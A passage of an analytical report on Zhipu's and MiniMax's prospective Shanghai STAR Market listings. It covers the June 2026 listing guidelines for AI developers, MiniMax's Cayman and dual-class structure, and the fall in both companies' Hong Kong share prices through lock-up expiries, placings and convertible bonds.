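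Zhipu's accounts would go out of date sooner. The plan it put to shareholders included a review of dealings with related parties from January 2023 to March 2026, which suggests that Zhipu was preparing an application with accounts up to 31 March. A prospectus can normally use accounts for six months after their closing date, or nine with an extension. The March accounts would therefore expire at the end of December at the latest, and an application in 2027 would need a newer audit.

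MiniMax was still in tutoring and preparing for acceptance as of its October progress report, the latest information available. It had passed the normal three-month minimum at the end of August, so the remaining time depended on its readiness and on whether it wanted to proceed. Its shares had fallen almost to their Hong Kong offer price by then, which gave it little reason to rush. The next quarterly report was due in mid-January 2027, but the CSRC's website could show a move to the acceptance stage before that.

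## The Shanghai rules for loss-making AI developers and companies incorporated abroad

The STAR Market has admitted loss-making companies since it opened in 2019. By June 2026 it had 609 listed companies and had allowed 62 unprofitable ones to list, according to 环球网's *科创板开板七年,硬科技矩阵引领产业跃迁* (2026). Only ten had special share structures. MiniMax's legal form would therefore be much more unusual on the exchange than Zhipu's losses.

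### The five entry standards

A mainland company must meet one of five standards in Rule 2.1.2 of the STAR Market's listing rules. Each includes a minimum expected market value, calculated at the company's offer price.

| Standard | Minimum expected market value | Other main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 billion yuan | Profits in each of the last two years, totalling at least 50 million yuan; or a profit in the last year and revenue of at least 100 million yuan |
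| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the last year; research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year; at least 100 million yuan of cash from operations over three years |
| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | No set profit or revenue; any necessary state approval, a large market and research results |

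A company with heavy losses and less than 200 million yuan of revenue can use only the fifth standard. Zhipu's 2023 accounts put it in that position, with revenue of about 125 million yuan.

Zhipu no longer has this problem. Its 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan was more than twice what the fourth standard requires, and it spent over four times its revenue on research that year, so it could also pass the second. When it first registered for tutoring, its 2024 revenue of 312.4 million yuan was just enough for the fourth standard. MiniMax's 2025 revenue of $79 million was about 535 million yuan at the June 2026 exchange rate, but MiniMax faces separate tests because it is incorporated abroad.

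A loss-making company can list in Shanghai under a standard other than the fifth. The chip designer Cambricon did so in 2020, when only drug developers had used the fifth. 21st Century Business Herald's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026) nevertheless treats MiniMax's and Zhipu's losses as proof that AI developers need the fifth standard.

The fifth standard probably appeals to Zhipu mainly because the regulator has publicly promised to support companies in its field. The exchange can reject a company even if it meets the figures in another standard, and an applicant in a supported field can expect more favorable treatment. However, Zhipu would have to prove more under the fifth standard. It will have to name its chosen standard in its draft prospectus.

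Loss-making companies can also list in Shenzhen. Its ChiNext board added a listing standard in 2026 that combines market value, revenue, revenue growth and research spending, as 畅 and 张 (2026), analysts at the brokerage Shanghai Securities, explain. MiniMax and Zhipu have both chosen the STAR Market instead.

### From drug developers to AI

The fifth standard suited drug developers, which can spend a decade on research before they sell anything. They must show that at least one main product has permission to enter phase II clinical trials, when researchers first test whether a drug works in patients. All 20 companies that had listed under the standard by mid-2025 were drug developers, 21st Century Business Herald reports.

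By then the route had been out of use for about two years. In March 2025 the CSRC promised to restore it cautiously, and on 31 March Zhipu signed its first tutoring agreement. In June 2025 the CSRC restarted the standard and extended it to AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft. It also created a "growth tier" within the STAR Market for companies that are not yet profitable.

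AI developers still did not know what would count as a research result after their field became eligible, since a language model has no equivalent of a clinical trial. The Shanghai Stock Exchange first set out the standard for rocket makers. Its *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第9号* requires them to have put a payload into orbit with a medium or large rocket that uses reusable technology.

AI developers got their own version on 17 June 2026. CSRC chairman Wu Qing told the Lujiazui Forum, an annual finance conference in Shanghai, that the regulator would apply the fifth standard to AI and support "high-quality" model developers in going public, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). The exchange issued Guidelines No. 10 the same day, 上海证券报 reported, and published an English notice on 18 June. Zhipu reached the acceptance stage of its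 tutoring also on 17 June.

### What Guidelines No. 10 requires

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号* has 15 short articles and almost no numbers. It covers companies that develop large models themselves, provide them as a service or build applications on them, as Zhipu and MiniMax both clearly do.

An applicant must show that its technology leads its industry. The evidence can include the size and complexity of its models, their reliability and safety, advances in agents or in handling images and sound, and their rankings over the past year in major Chinese and foreign evaluations. This wording is stricter than that of the rocket guidelines, which require only a "clear" advantage.

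Zhipu's GLM-5.2 ranked second that week on Code Arena's list for building web pages, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*. 上海证券报 ranks it first among "available" models, perhaps because the newspaper left out Anthropic's. For MiniMax, the newspaper cites M3, which had several scores near the top of independent tests and uses the company's own version of sparse attention, which reduces computation by having the model focus on part of a long text. Both companies can make a reasonable case, but a ranking from June may be worth little in an application months later because competitors often release new models.

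To meet the requirement for research results, a company must have released "at least one large model product", in the words of the Shanghai Stock Exchange's English notice, and the product must be in large-scale use by the time the company applies. The guidelines set no minimum number of users. Applicants can cite users, recent calls to their models, download rankings and examples of real use.

This should be the easiest condition for both companies to meet. Zhipu's online platform had annual recurring revenue of about 1.7 billion yuan, sixty times the level of a year earlier, according to figures 财经网 published in June. MiniMax had served 236 million users and 214,000 business customers and developers by the end of 2025, according to 雷达财经's *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026). These totals are cumulative, so they include people who tried an app once and left. MiniMax's eightfold growth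 in business revenue in the first half of 2026 is better evidence of current use.

Besides releasing a model, a developer must have the approvals, assessments and filings that Chinese law requires before it offers a model to the public. Zhipu and MiniMax were in the first group of companies to complete this process for chatbots, in August 2023, but they must keep their filings current as they launch new services.

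The broad market conditions require a company to have a prominent position in its industry, a clear and large target market, and a definite plan for making money. Zhipu can cite the research firm Frost & Sullivan, which ranked it first by 2024 revenue among China's independent developers of general-purpose models and second among all developers. MiniMax's rapid growth abroad helps it show demand. Neither has to forecast when it will make a profit, but an applicant fails if its commercial prospects are so weak that they threaten its survival.

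The Shanghai Stock Exchange's explanatory notes, *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号》起草说明*, add that investment by experienced professional investors is an important factor in judging a company's position. Both companies have many such investors. After MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, Alibaba owned 12.52% of the company, according to Lei Diwang's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026).

The guidelines' compliance requirements could cause more trouble. They cover data security, privacy, intellectual property, fair competition, technology exports and cross-border data transfers. The obvious difficulty for Zhipu is the accusation about users' code and ZCode. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025, alleging that its video generator Hailuo AI copied their characters. MiniMax also earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, so the cross-border rules affect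 more of its business.

The listing rules, not the guidelines, set the minimum market value. It is 4 billion yuan ($591 million), according to *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026). Even after a steep fall, Zhipu was worth HK$255.7 billion (about 221 billion yuan) on 16 October, 55 times the minimum.

The prospectus must accurately describe the company's technology, stage of development, approvals, market and business plan, and warn investors that its research or sales may fail. The securities firm sponsoring the application must check these statements and give a clear opinion on them.

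The guidelines may not be meant for Zhipu. Their stated purpose is to support good developers that have not yet reached "a certain scale of revenue", in Shen's translation, and Zhipu took in 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026. This probably does not disqualify Zhipu, because the guidelines set no upper limit, but the exchange could reasonably ask why it had not chosen a standard based on revenue. Smaller developers that have not listed anywhere may need the new rules more.

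### Zhipu's simpler legal form

Zhipu's listed company, 北京智谱华章科技股份有限公司, is a joint stock company incorporated in Beijing and subject to Chinese company law. Each of its shares carries one vote. Under STAR Market rules, it is an ordinary applicant that also has H shares.

CICC, Zhipu's first tutoring adviser, Qingdao Port and the trailer maker CIMC Vehicles all listed in Hong Kong before listing on the mainland. An investment banker told the news site Huanqiu in June 2025 that this route was fairly mature, but that only Shanghai had any experience with companies incorporated abroad returning to list on the mainland.

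### MiniMax's Cayman Islands company

According to its listing document, MiniMax Group Inc. was formed in the Cayman Islands on 30 June 2021. It owns the Shanghai and Beijing companies that run the business. Chinese regulators call a company like this, which operates mainly in mainland China but has a parent company registered elsewhere, a "red chip".

Red chips used to be common among Chinese internet companies, whose foreign investors preferred offshore law, but new ones are now rare. Of the 82 mainland businesses that listed in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026, 81 sold H shares, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). The CSRC took a median of 187 days to clear H-share companies for overseas listings and 344 days for red chips.

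ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* reports that the CSRC had also asked some red chips to reincorporate in China before it would approve an overseas listing. Those requests do not apply to MiniMax, which is already listed in Hong Kong, but they show that the CSRC prefers companies to be incorporated in China.

Since 2018, China has let selected red chips list at home without dismantling their foreign structure. *红筹企业保留红筹架构境内上市* (陈, 张 and 王, 2020) describes the first case on the STAR Market, the chipmaker China Resources Microelectronics. SMIC followed in July 2020. The cancer-drug developer BeiGene, then also a Cayman Islands company, listed there in 2021 while making large losses, so it is perhaps the closest precedent for MiniMax.

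MiniMax's announcement of 31 May refers to "RMB shares" (RMB is the yuan) rather than A shares. For a red chip, these are new ordinary shares in the foreign parent that investors buy and trade in yuan in Shanghai. MiniMax's would presumably be Class A shares, like those in Hong Kong. The shares' nominal value is in dollars, at $0.0001 each. This is no obstacle, because the exchange has had rules for share capital in foreign currencies since 2020, as the law firm Akin Gump (2020) notes.

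The same rules require pre-listing investors to convert their preferred shares into ordinary shares and give up their special rights. MiniMax's investors did this when it listed in Hong Kong.

MiniMax uses international accounting standards, so its accounts need more work for a Shanghai listing. The CSRC's *公开发行证券的公司信息披露编报规则第24号* (2019) allows a red chip to use Chinese standards, or to keep international ones and show how the results would differ under the Chinese standards. MiniMax would probably choose the second option, because its Hong Kong investors already know its figures under international standards.

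MiniMax's group also includes a "consolidated affiliated entity". Companies normally use this term for a business they control by contract rather than ownership, often because China limits foreign ownership in fields such as online services. Shanghai can accept such arrangements, but the CSRC consults the responsible ministries before deciding. If the contracts failed, shareholders could lose their claim on that part of the business, so the prospectus would have to explain the risk in detail.

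### The market-value test for companies listed abroad

A red chip that already trades abroad must pass one of two separate tests instead of meeting one of the five standards. When the pilot began in 2018, only companies worth at least 200 billion yuan could apply. In April 2020 the CSRC added a second option for companies worth at least 20 billion yuan, according to the State Council's English website. These smaller companies must have "self-developed, world-leading technologies", strength in innovation and a strong position in their industry.

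Both thresholds were still in force in June 2025, when Huanqiu described them in an article about Shenzhen. They come from the CSRC's national rules, so they apply in Shanghai too. They may have changed since then, but the reports on the June 2026 reforms don't mention any change.

MiniMax's value in Hong Kong dollars has to be converted before it can be compared with these thresholds. The exchange rates that Shen and Liu used in June imply that a Hong Kong dollar was worth about 0.864 yuan:

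29 May: HK$263.5 billion × 0.864 = 228 billion yuan

16 October: HK$65.2 billion × 0.864 = 56 billion yuan

MiniMax's market value met the higher threshold, which has no technology condition, on the day it signed its tutoring agreement. One trading day later, the fall on 1 June brought its value below the threshold, to HK$222 billion, or 192 billion yuan.

By October MiniMax was far below the higher threshold but still worth nearly three times the lower one. With about 352 million shares in issue, its share price would have to fall from HK$185.1 to about HK$66 before it missed the lower threshold too. MiniMax could therefore still list in Shanghai despite the fall in its shares, but its case now depends on its technology as well as its size.

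The pilot's 2018 rules use the average market value over the 120 trading days before the application, not the value on a single day. The higher prices of May and June would have raised the average for an application in mid-October, but the longer the shares stayed low, the less those months would help.

Regulators have not applied the "world-leading" test literally. SMIC was worth less than 200 billion yuan when it applied in 2020, so it had to use the lower threshold, and it qualified even though its chipmaking was years behind that of Taiwan's TSMC. To meet the test, MiniMax could use much the same evidence that Guidelines No. 10 requires. The guidelines do not mention red chips, and MiniMax may never need to apply under the fifth standard, but they show what the exchange considers good technology in this field.

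### Ten votes a share

MiniMax faces additional tests because its shares carry unequal voting rights. Only Yan Junjie and his co-founder Yun Yeyi hold the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Yan's largest holding company, Alpha EXP, had 19.96% of the shares and 59.98% of the votes at the start of June, Lei Diwang reports.

The STAR Market allows this arrangement if the company set it up before listing and meets several limits:

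| STAR Market requirement | MiniMax |
| --- | --- |
| Expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan; or at least 5 billion yuan and revenue of at least 500 million yuan | 56 billion yuan on 16 October; 2025 revenue of about 535 million yuan |
| No more than ten votes per share | Ten |
| Holders of the extra votes are directors and together own at least 10% of the company | Yan and Yun are directors; Yan alone owned about a quarter after the Hong Kong listing |
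| Ordinary shares carry at least 10% of the votes | About 22% at the start of June |

The last figure follows from Alpha EXP's holding. Its 62.6 million Class B shares were 19.96% of the company, so MiniMax had about 313.6 million shares. Alpha EXP's shares carried 626 million votes, or 59.98% of the total, so there were about 1,044 million votes. Both totals are possible only if MiniMax had about 81 million Class B shares and 232 million Class A shares. The Class A shares therefore carried about 232 million votes, or 22% of the total. New RMB shares would raise this percentage slightly.

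MiniMax passes all four tests, but its voting rules might still need changes. Hong Kong requires one vote per share on changes to the company's constitution or the rights of a class of shares, the appointment or removal of independent directors, the choice of auditor and a voluntary winding-up. Shanghai also requires it for mergers and for splitting up the company. Cayman Islands law would continue to govern much else, although the STAR Market expects a red chip to protect investors about as well as mainland law does.

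### Are the looser rules safe for investors?

Supporters of the June reform argue that profit requirements do not suit AI model developers. Peng Zhaohui (彭朝晖), an investment banker at Ping An Securities, said that these companies spend heavily on research and become profitable late (昝, 2026, *深化资本市场改革 以制度包容赋能新质生产力发展*). Bankers told 上海证券报 that a profit test would force a developer to choose between putting short-term earnings ahead of its technology and giving up mainland funding.

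The American companies' finances partly support this argument. 21st Century Business Herald cites reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and costs of about $34 billion, and that Anthropic made its first operating profit only in the second quarter of 2026. A strict profit test would have excluded both when they were growing fastest, though it would also have protected small investors from their losses.

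Mainland investors also had few AI developers to choose from. Li Qiusuo (李求索), a strategist at CICC, told 昝 that China was among the world's leaders in AI but had few AI companies on its own exchanges. CICC and Ping An Securities both earn fees from listings, but his point about the lack of choice is hard to dispute.

The record of the fifth standard is encouraging so far. The combined revenue of the 23 biomedical companies that had used it rose 34.9% in 2025, to 19.8 billion yuan, and eighteen of them had revenue of more than 100 million yuan (张, 2026, *科创板公司去年净利润预计同比增长近三成*). However, a few strong companies can lift combined revenue even when others are weak. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a successful drug has years of patent protection, while a leading model can lose its place within months.

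The conditions for AI developers are also easier to interpret loosely, because "large-scale application" has no agreed measure. By comparison, a drug regulator decides whether a trial can go ahead, and it is easy to verify that a rocket has reached orbit. The exchange, in its English notice, describes large-scale application as strong evidence that a model's business is viable, but a company can attract millions of users by charging them less than it spends. MiniMax and Zhipu both earned a gross profit in the first half of 2026, but it covered only a small part of their research costs.

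A minimum market value also doesn't offer much protection, because a company meets it most easily when its shares are most expensive. If MiniMax had sold RMB shares at its 29 May price and the Shanghai price had then followed the Hong Kong price, buyers would have lost 78% of their money by 16 October.

Regulators protect investors mainly by keeping inexperienced ones out and warning the others. Investors still need 500,000 yuan and two years' experience to trade on the STAR Market. Unprofitable companies go into the growth tier and carry a "U" after their short names, and individuals must sign a special risk statement before buying shares in newly listed ones. 张 reports that six of the tier's 39 companies, including Cambricon and BeiGene, were expected to leave it after their 2025 results.

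If a company lists while making losses, its controlling shareholders cannot sell their existing shares for three full financial years unless it becomes profitable sooner. If Zhipu listed in 2027 and continued to lose money, its founders could not sell until 2031. The sponsor must also buy shares through an affiliated company and hold them for two years. In an offering of 15 billion yuan, the required investment would be 2%, or 300 million yuan.

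These measures give insiders a reason to care about the company's later performance, but they do not stop investors from paying too much. Under one of its main delisting rules, the STAR Market can remove a company that reports a loss and less than 100 million yuan of revenue, but for companies that use the fifth standard, the rule applies only from the fourth full year after listing. Zhipu and MiniMax already have far more revenue than that, so neither would be at risk under this rule, however large its losses.

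## Share sales in Hong Kong and the fall in prices from June to December 2026

By late November 2026, MiniMax's shares traded at about half their Hong Kong offer price. Zhipu's shares had lost more than four-fifths of their peak value by mid-October, though investors who bought in its January offering still had a large profit. Between July and September, the two companies raised more than HK$85 billion in Hong Kong from new shares and bonds, about eight times what their listings had raised.

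The table gives closing prices unless it says otherwise, and measures each gain from the offer prices of HK$116.2 and HK$165.

| Date | Zhipu | Gain since listing | MiniMax | Gain since listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 May | About HK$1,400 to HK$1,500 | About 1,100% to 1,200% | HK$840 | 409% |
| 1 June | | | HK$708 | 329% |
| 22 June | HK$2,980 (high) | 2,465% | HK$616.50 | 274% |
| 8 July | HK$1,825 | 1,471% | About HK$363 | 120% |
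| 9 July | HK$1,989 (morning high) | 1,612% | HK$297.40 | 80% |
| 10 July | | | HK$268.60 | 63% |
| 2 October | HK$626.50 | 439% | | |
| 16 October | About HK$524 | 351% | HK$185.10 | 12% |
| 20 October | | | HK$168.30 (low) | 2% |
| 25 November | | | HK$87.40 | −47% |

Zhipu's share price for 16 October is its market value that day divided by its roughly 488 million shares. MiniMax's share price for 8 July is calculated from its 18% fall the next day.

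### From the June peak to the November low

MiniMax's shares fell almost 16% on 1 June, the day it launched its M3 model. Three weeks later they were at about HK$500. They rose 23% on 22 June, then fell 17% the next day in a sell-off of technology shares across Asia, in which South Korea's main index lost 10%.

Zhipu's shares, by contrast, rose in June. They gained as much as 48% on 15 June, 每日经济新闻 reported, around the time the company released GLM-5.2 as an open model. A week later they reached HK$2,980. At that price Zhipu was worth HK$1.33 trillion, more than any other company in the Hang Seng Tech Index except Tencent and Alibaba, according to 国际投行研究报告. Another report put Zhipu's value on the same day at HK$1.07 trillion, or about HK$2,400 a share, so the price had probably fallen well below its peak by the close.

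Zhipu's shares were still at HK$1,825 on 8 July. By mid-September they were trading below HK$714, and by 16 October they were down 82% from their peak.

MiniMax's shares fell as low as HK$168.30 on 20 October, their lowest price since listing up to that point, according to 财新网's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026). On 25 November they fell 13.81% to HK$87.40, according to *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* in 证券时报 (Securities Times). At that price, buyers in the January offering had lost 47%, and buyers at the March record of HK$1,330 had lost 93%.

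### Who could sell in July

When a lock-up ends, the number of shares that can trade rises sharply overnight, although the company has issued no new ones. The price then depends on how many holders want to sell. Investors know the date in advance, and traders who expect selling often sell first, so part of any fall can come before the lock-up ends. Zhipu's shares fell 14.6% on 6 July, two days before its first big lock-up expiry.

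Zhipu's lock-up ended on 7 July and MiniMax's on 8 July, so holders could sell from the mornings of 8 and 9 July respectively. According to Chan, the lock-ups covered 25.68 million of Zhipu's 446 million shares (5.8%) and 150 million of MiniMax's 314 million (48%).

Zhipu's 25.68 million shares all belonged to its 11 cornerstone investors. MiniMax's cornerstone investors held about 16.5 million shares, and the other 133 million or so belonged mainly to investors who had backed the company before it listed.

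Chinese company law explains almost all of this difference. It bars Zhipu's early investors from selling for one year because Zhipu is a mainland company. MiniMax's early investors only had to wait the six months they had agreed to.

The share table in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) allows an estimate of the rule's effect. Zhipu had 221.3 million H shares in early July, of which it had sold 43.0 million in its offering. Earlier holders had the other 178.3 million, including 10.0 million owned by the founders' group. If the remaining 168.3 million had become tradable in July along with the cornerstone shares, the total would have been 194 million shares, or 43.5% of the company, close to MiniMax's 48%.

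Zhipu's bar ends around 8 January 2027. (Its unlisted shares will still be unable to trade in Hong Kong then.)

The increase in MiniMax's tradable shares is harder to measure, because some early investors may have been free to sell before July. Between 17 million and about 82 million shares could be traded before the unlocking, so the supply grew between threefold and tenfold. Zhipu's tradable shares rose from 17.35 million to 43 million, about two and a half times as many.

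Both companies tried to calm investors. On 8 July MiniMax told reporters that more than 80% of its pre-listing and cornerstone shareholders meant to keep their shares, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax解禁前夕 超八成Pre IPO及基石股东表态长期持有*. These shareholders included Alibaba, miHoYo and the investment firms Boyu and IDG. Almost 70% of Zhipu's cornerstone investors said something similar.

MiniMax's shares still fell 18% the next day. Holders who had stated their intentions could still sell, and the remaining holders could have caused the fall on their own. If the remaining holders owned a fifth of the 150 million shares, they had 30 million to sell, almost twice the minimum number that had been trading before.

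Zhipu's shares closed about 7% above their five-day average on the first day that locked-up shares could be sold. One reason is that the release of shares was smaller than MiniMax's. Buyers were also much keener on Zhipu then, so comparing the two companies cannot isolate the effect of the lock-up.

Some of Zhipu's other shareholders have talked about selling. Luster LightTech (凌云光), a machine-vision company listed in Shanghai, got its own shareholders' permission to sell up to 334,800 of its 1.84 million Zhipu shares, according to 国际投行研究报告. Managers at Meituan, the food-delivery group, have said they would actively consider selling listed investments once their lock-ups end. Meituan owns 3.86% of Zhipu, about fifty times as much as Luster could sell, but had not disclosed any sale by early October.

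### How a placing and a convertible bond work

In a placing, a listed company hires a bank to sell new shares to a small group of investors, usually overnight. The bank offers a discount because the buyers must take a large block at once and the price may fall when other investors hear about the sale. The company does not need a shareholder vote for each placing if shareholders have already given the board a "general mandate" to issue shares. Zhipu's shareholders approved one on 22 June for up to 89.2 million shares, a fifth of the company.

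Existing holders pay for the discount, but the cost is small. In theory, the price should settle at the average value of the old and new shares:

Price after placing = (old shares × old price + new shares × placing price) ÷ all shares

That gives about HK$1,815 for Zhipu's July placing, compared with HK$1,825 before, and about HK$294 for MiniMax's, compared with HK$297.40. A bigger fall must have another cause, such as worry that the company badly needs money or that the new holders will soon sell.

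A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can swap for new shares at a fixed price. MiniMax's bonds pay no interest and can be swapped for shares at HK$335 each. An investor with HK$1 million of bonds can swap them for about 2,985 shares. If the share price is HK$400, those shares are worth HK$1.19 million, so the investor would rather have them than the money back. If the price stays below HK$335, the investor keeps the bonds and asks for repayment.

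The company borrows without interest and, if its shares do well, sells them at a higher price than in a placing. Otherwise, it must repay the debt in cash.

### The July and September deals

| | Zhipu, July | Zhipu, September | MiniMax, July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New shares | 19.78 million | About 22 million | 35.6 million |
| Price per share | HK$1,588 | HK$714 | HK$268 |
| Discount to the last close | 12.99% | | 9.89% |
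| New shares as a percentage of the enlarged company | 4.25% | About 4.5% | 10.19% |
| Money from shares | HK$31.4 billion | About HK$15.7 billion | HK$9.5 billion |
| Money from convertible bonds | None | About HK$23.5 billion | HK$6.5 billion |
| Total | HK$31.4 billion | About HK$39 billion | HK$16.0 billion |

Zhipu agreed its placing before the market opened on 9 July, one day after the cornerstone investors became free to sell. The deal closed on 13 July, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). Linklaters (2026), which advised Zhipu, calls it by far the largest deal of the year in Asia's technology and AI sector. Large American institutions could buy shares in the placing, which they had not been allowed to do in the January offering.

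Zhipu's shares rose as much as 9% that morning on news of the placing, to HK$1,989, according to Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. Shares in Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai chipmaker that had listed on the same day as Zhipu, also rose after it announced its own placing at a 15% discount. The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion* puts the possible total from that week's technology placings at HK$68 billion and cites a Bloomberg report that investors wanted more Zhipu shares than were on sale.

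Zhipu needed the money sooner than it had planned. By 30 June it had spent HK$4.59 billion of the HK$4.90 billion it netted from the January offering, leaving HK$308 million. The company said it would spend the money it raised in July on research, computing power (including repaying loans for it), acquisitions and working capital, and expected to use all of it by the end of 2027.

As part of the July placing, Zhipu agreed not to issue more shares without the placing agent's consent for 60 days after completion, until 11 September. By Monday 14 September, it had arranged a second placing, at HK$714 a share, along with convertible bonds.

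国际投行研究报告, a partly AI-generated blog, reports that the September deal placed shares at HK$714 each and raised about $5 billion in total. It also reports that mainland investors held 37.29 million Zhipu shares through Stock Connect, or 14.17% of the H shares, which implies a total of 263 million H shares. Zhipu had 241 million after the July placing, so it had added about 22 million. The blog's market value for 2 October implies the same number. At the placing price, the new shares would have raised HK$15.7 billion, and the bonds the rest.

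Zhipu sold a slightly larger stake in September than in July but raised half as much money. The July buyers were down 60.5% by 2 October, and the September buyers were down 12.3% within three weeks.

MiniMax had less choice about its timing. It announced its deal on 10 July, after the 18% fall, at a placing price only a fifth of the March record. 东方财富网's *MINIMAX：拟配售3560万股新A类股份* (2026) gives the discount as 9.89%. The shares closed that day at HK$268.60, almost exactly the placing price (Liu, 2026, *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day*). They had fallen nearly 10%, although the dilution from selling new shares at that discount justified a fall of only 1%. Some buyers of convertible bonds also sell the company's shares to hedge against a fall, which may have pushed the price down further.

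Yan Junjie announced on the same day that he would take no pay until MiniMax achieved artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks). The announcement had no visible effect on the share price.

According to MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate*, the placing cut Yan's holding from 25.2% of the company to 22.7%. If all the bonds were converted, MiniMax would issue another 19.4 million shares and Yan's holding would fall to 21.5%. The new investors would then own a combined 14.9%.

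Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026) reports that about 80% of the money is for AI infrastructure and model research, including new accelerator chips and fast networks. About 10% is for selling agent products abroad.

A high share price helps a company that needs cash, because it can raise more by selling the same stake. In the two July placings, Zhipu raised HK$7.4 billion for each 1% of the enlarged company, while MiniMax raised HK$0.94 billion, though the two were spending similar amounts on research. Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*, saw the deal as a sign of how far the companies' fortunes had diverged.

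MiniMax will probably have to repay its HK$6.5 billion (about $830 million) of convertible bonds in 2027, which seemed less likely in July. At HK$87.40, the shares would have had to almost quadruple before bondholders wanted to convert. A MiniMax subsidiary issued the bonds with a guarantee from the parent company, according to Maples Group. MiniMax can probably afford the repayment, because its cash at the end of June plus the July proceeds came to roughly $3.3 billion. The repayment and a year of spending at its first-half pace would together use about $1.9 billion. That would leave about $1.4 billion, much less for the next model than the headline figure of HK$16 billion suggested.

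### Why the shares fell

The supply of shares fits Zhipu's fall best. A small float had magnified the rise, and between June and September the float grew almost fivefold. The cornerstone unlocking added 25.7 million shares, the July placing 19.8 million and the September placing about 22 million. Multiplying the tradable shares by their price gives a surprising result:

22 June: 17.35 million × HK$2,980 = HK$51.7 billion

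2 October: 84.8 million × HK$626.50 = HK$53.1 billion

The shares that investors could trade were worth about the same in total in October as at the peak, although there were five times as many of them. This does not prove that the added supply caused the fall in price, since the match may be partly luck, and Zhipu's shares rose on the morning it announced the first placing. But it helps explain the loss of about HK$1 trillion in market value, because most of that value was in shares that nobody could sell.

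January 2027 is a worrying date for shareholders because the number of tradable H shares could triple, to about 263 million, when the one-year bar on sales ends.

Share supply explains the fall in MiniMax's price less well. The unlocking and the placing together took the price from about HK$363 to HK$268.60 in two days, a fall of 26%. But the shares had already lost 57% between 29 May and 8 July, perhaps partly in anticipation, and they lost another 67% between 10 July and 25 November, when the company issued few new shares. Early investors may have sold steadily throughout that second period, but there is no public count of their sales.

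Buying by mainland investors did not stop MiniMax's share price from falling either. The company joined Stock Connect on 6 August, and its shares rose as much as 22.8% that day, according to 财新网. Over three days in mid-November, mainland investors bought a net HK$596 million of MiniMax shares through Stock Connect, but the price fell 20.5%.

Competition better explains the fall in MiniMax's share price. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Moonshot's Kimi all cut the prices of their online services in September. MiniMax was competing on value for money, a strategy Yan had stressed to investors in August, and had released no new text model for more than four months. On 19 October it launched M3.1 Flash at much lower prices than M3. DeepSeek released a model the same day and called it the best value on the market.

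The table shows MiniMax's mainland prices in yuan per million tokens. Cached input is text that the system has already processed and can reuse cheaply.

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M3, inputs up to 512,000 tokens | 2.1 | 8.4 | 0.42 |
| M3, longer inputs | 4.2 | 16.8 | 0.84 |
| M3.1 Flash (October) | 1 | 4 | 0.1 |
| M4 (December) | 5 | 20 | 0.3 |

MiniMax said that M3.1 Flash cut the overall cost of use by 70%. The list price fell by 52% for ordinary inputs and by 76% for long ones. With a gross margin of 17.9%, MiniMax could halve its prices only if it also roughly halved its costs. The shares rose briefly on 20 October and then fell to their record low, which suggests that investors doubted it could do so.

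Zhipu's gross margin fell from about 50% in the first half of 2025 to 26.4% in the first half of 2026. That is a good reason for a lower share price, but Zhipu reported the figure only in August, after its shares had already fallen well below their peak. MiniMax's results that month do not seem to have hurt its shares, which gained 16% on 31 August.

Reports about ZCode and users' code began on 18 September, and Zhipu's shares fell for six trading days in a row. The accusation could do lasting harm to a company that depends on programmers' subscriptions, but it cannot explain the collapse in the share price. The shares were already trading below HK$714 on 14 September, so roughly 96% of the drop from HK$2,980 to HK$626.50 had happened before the first report. The September price cuts also came too late to explain most of the drop.

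Falls in the wider market explain some of the worst days. MiniMax's 17% fall on 23 June came during the regional sell-off, and on 2 October Zhipu lost 2.3% while the Hang Seng Index lost 2.6%. On 15 October both companies' shares fell more than 10%. On 16 November MiniMax was down more than 13% in early trading and Zhipu more than 10%, and both fell again on 20 November. Investors were evidently selling Chinese model developers as a group on those days.

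A falling market can't explain why MiniMax's shares ended up below their offer price while Zhipu's, in October, were still at four and a half times theirs. Analysts were already treating the two companies differently by early July. JPMorgan, which had picked both in February, raised its price target for Zhipu in steps from HK$400 to HK$1,800 and sharply cut its target for MiniMax. Zhipu had a model near the top of the programming rankings and had raised its prices that year, while MiniMax was cutting its prices. The most convincing explanation for the falls is that MiniMax had a large number of shares become free to sell, followed by months of doubt about its products, and that Zhipu's share price had been sustainable only while very few of its shares could be traded.

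### The rise in late November and early December

Both companies' shares began to recover before either company had released news that would explain it. Both rose more than 20% on 27 November, two days after MiniMax's low, when technology shares were generally recovering, 证券时报 reports. The cause was probably shared, since Zhipu gained as much as MiniMax.

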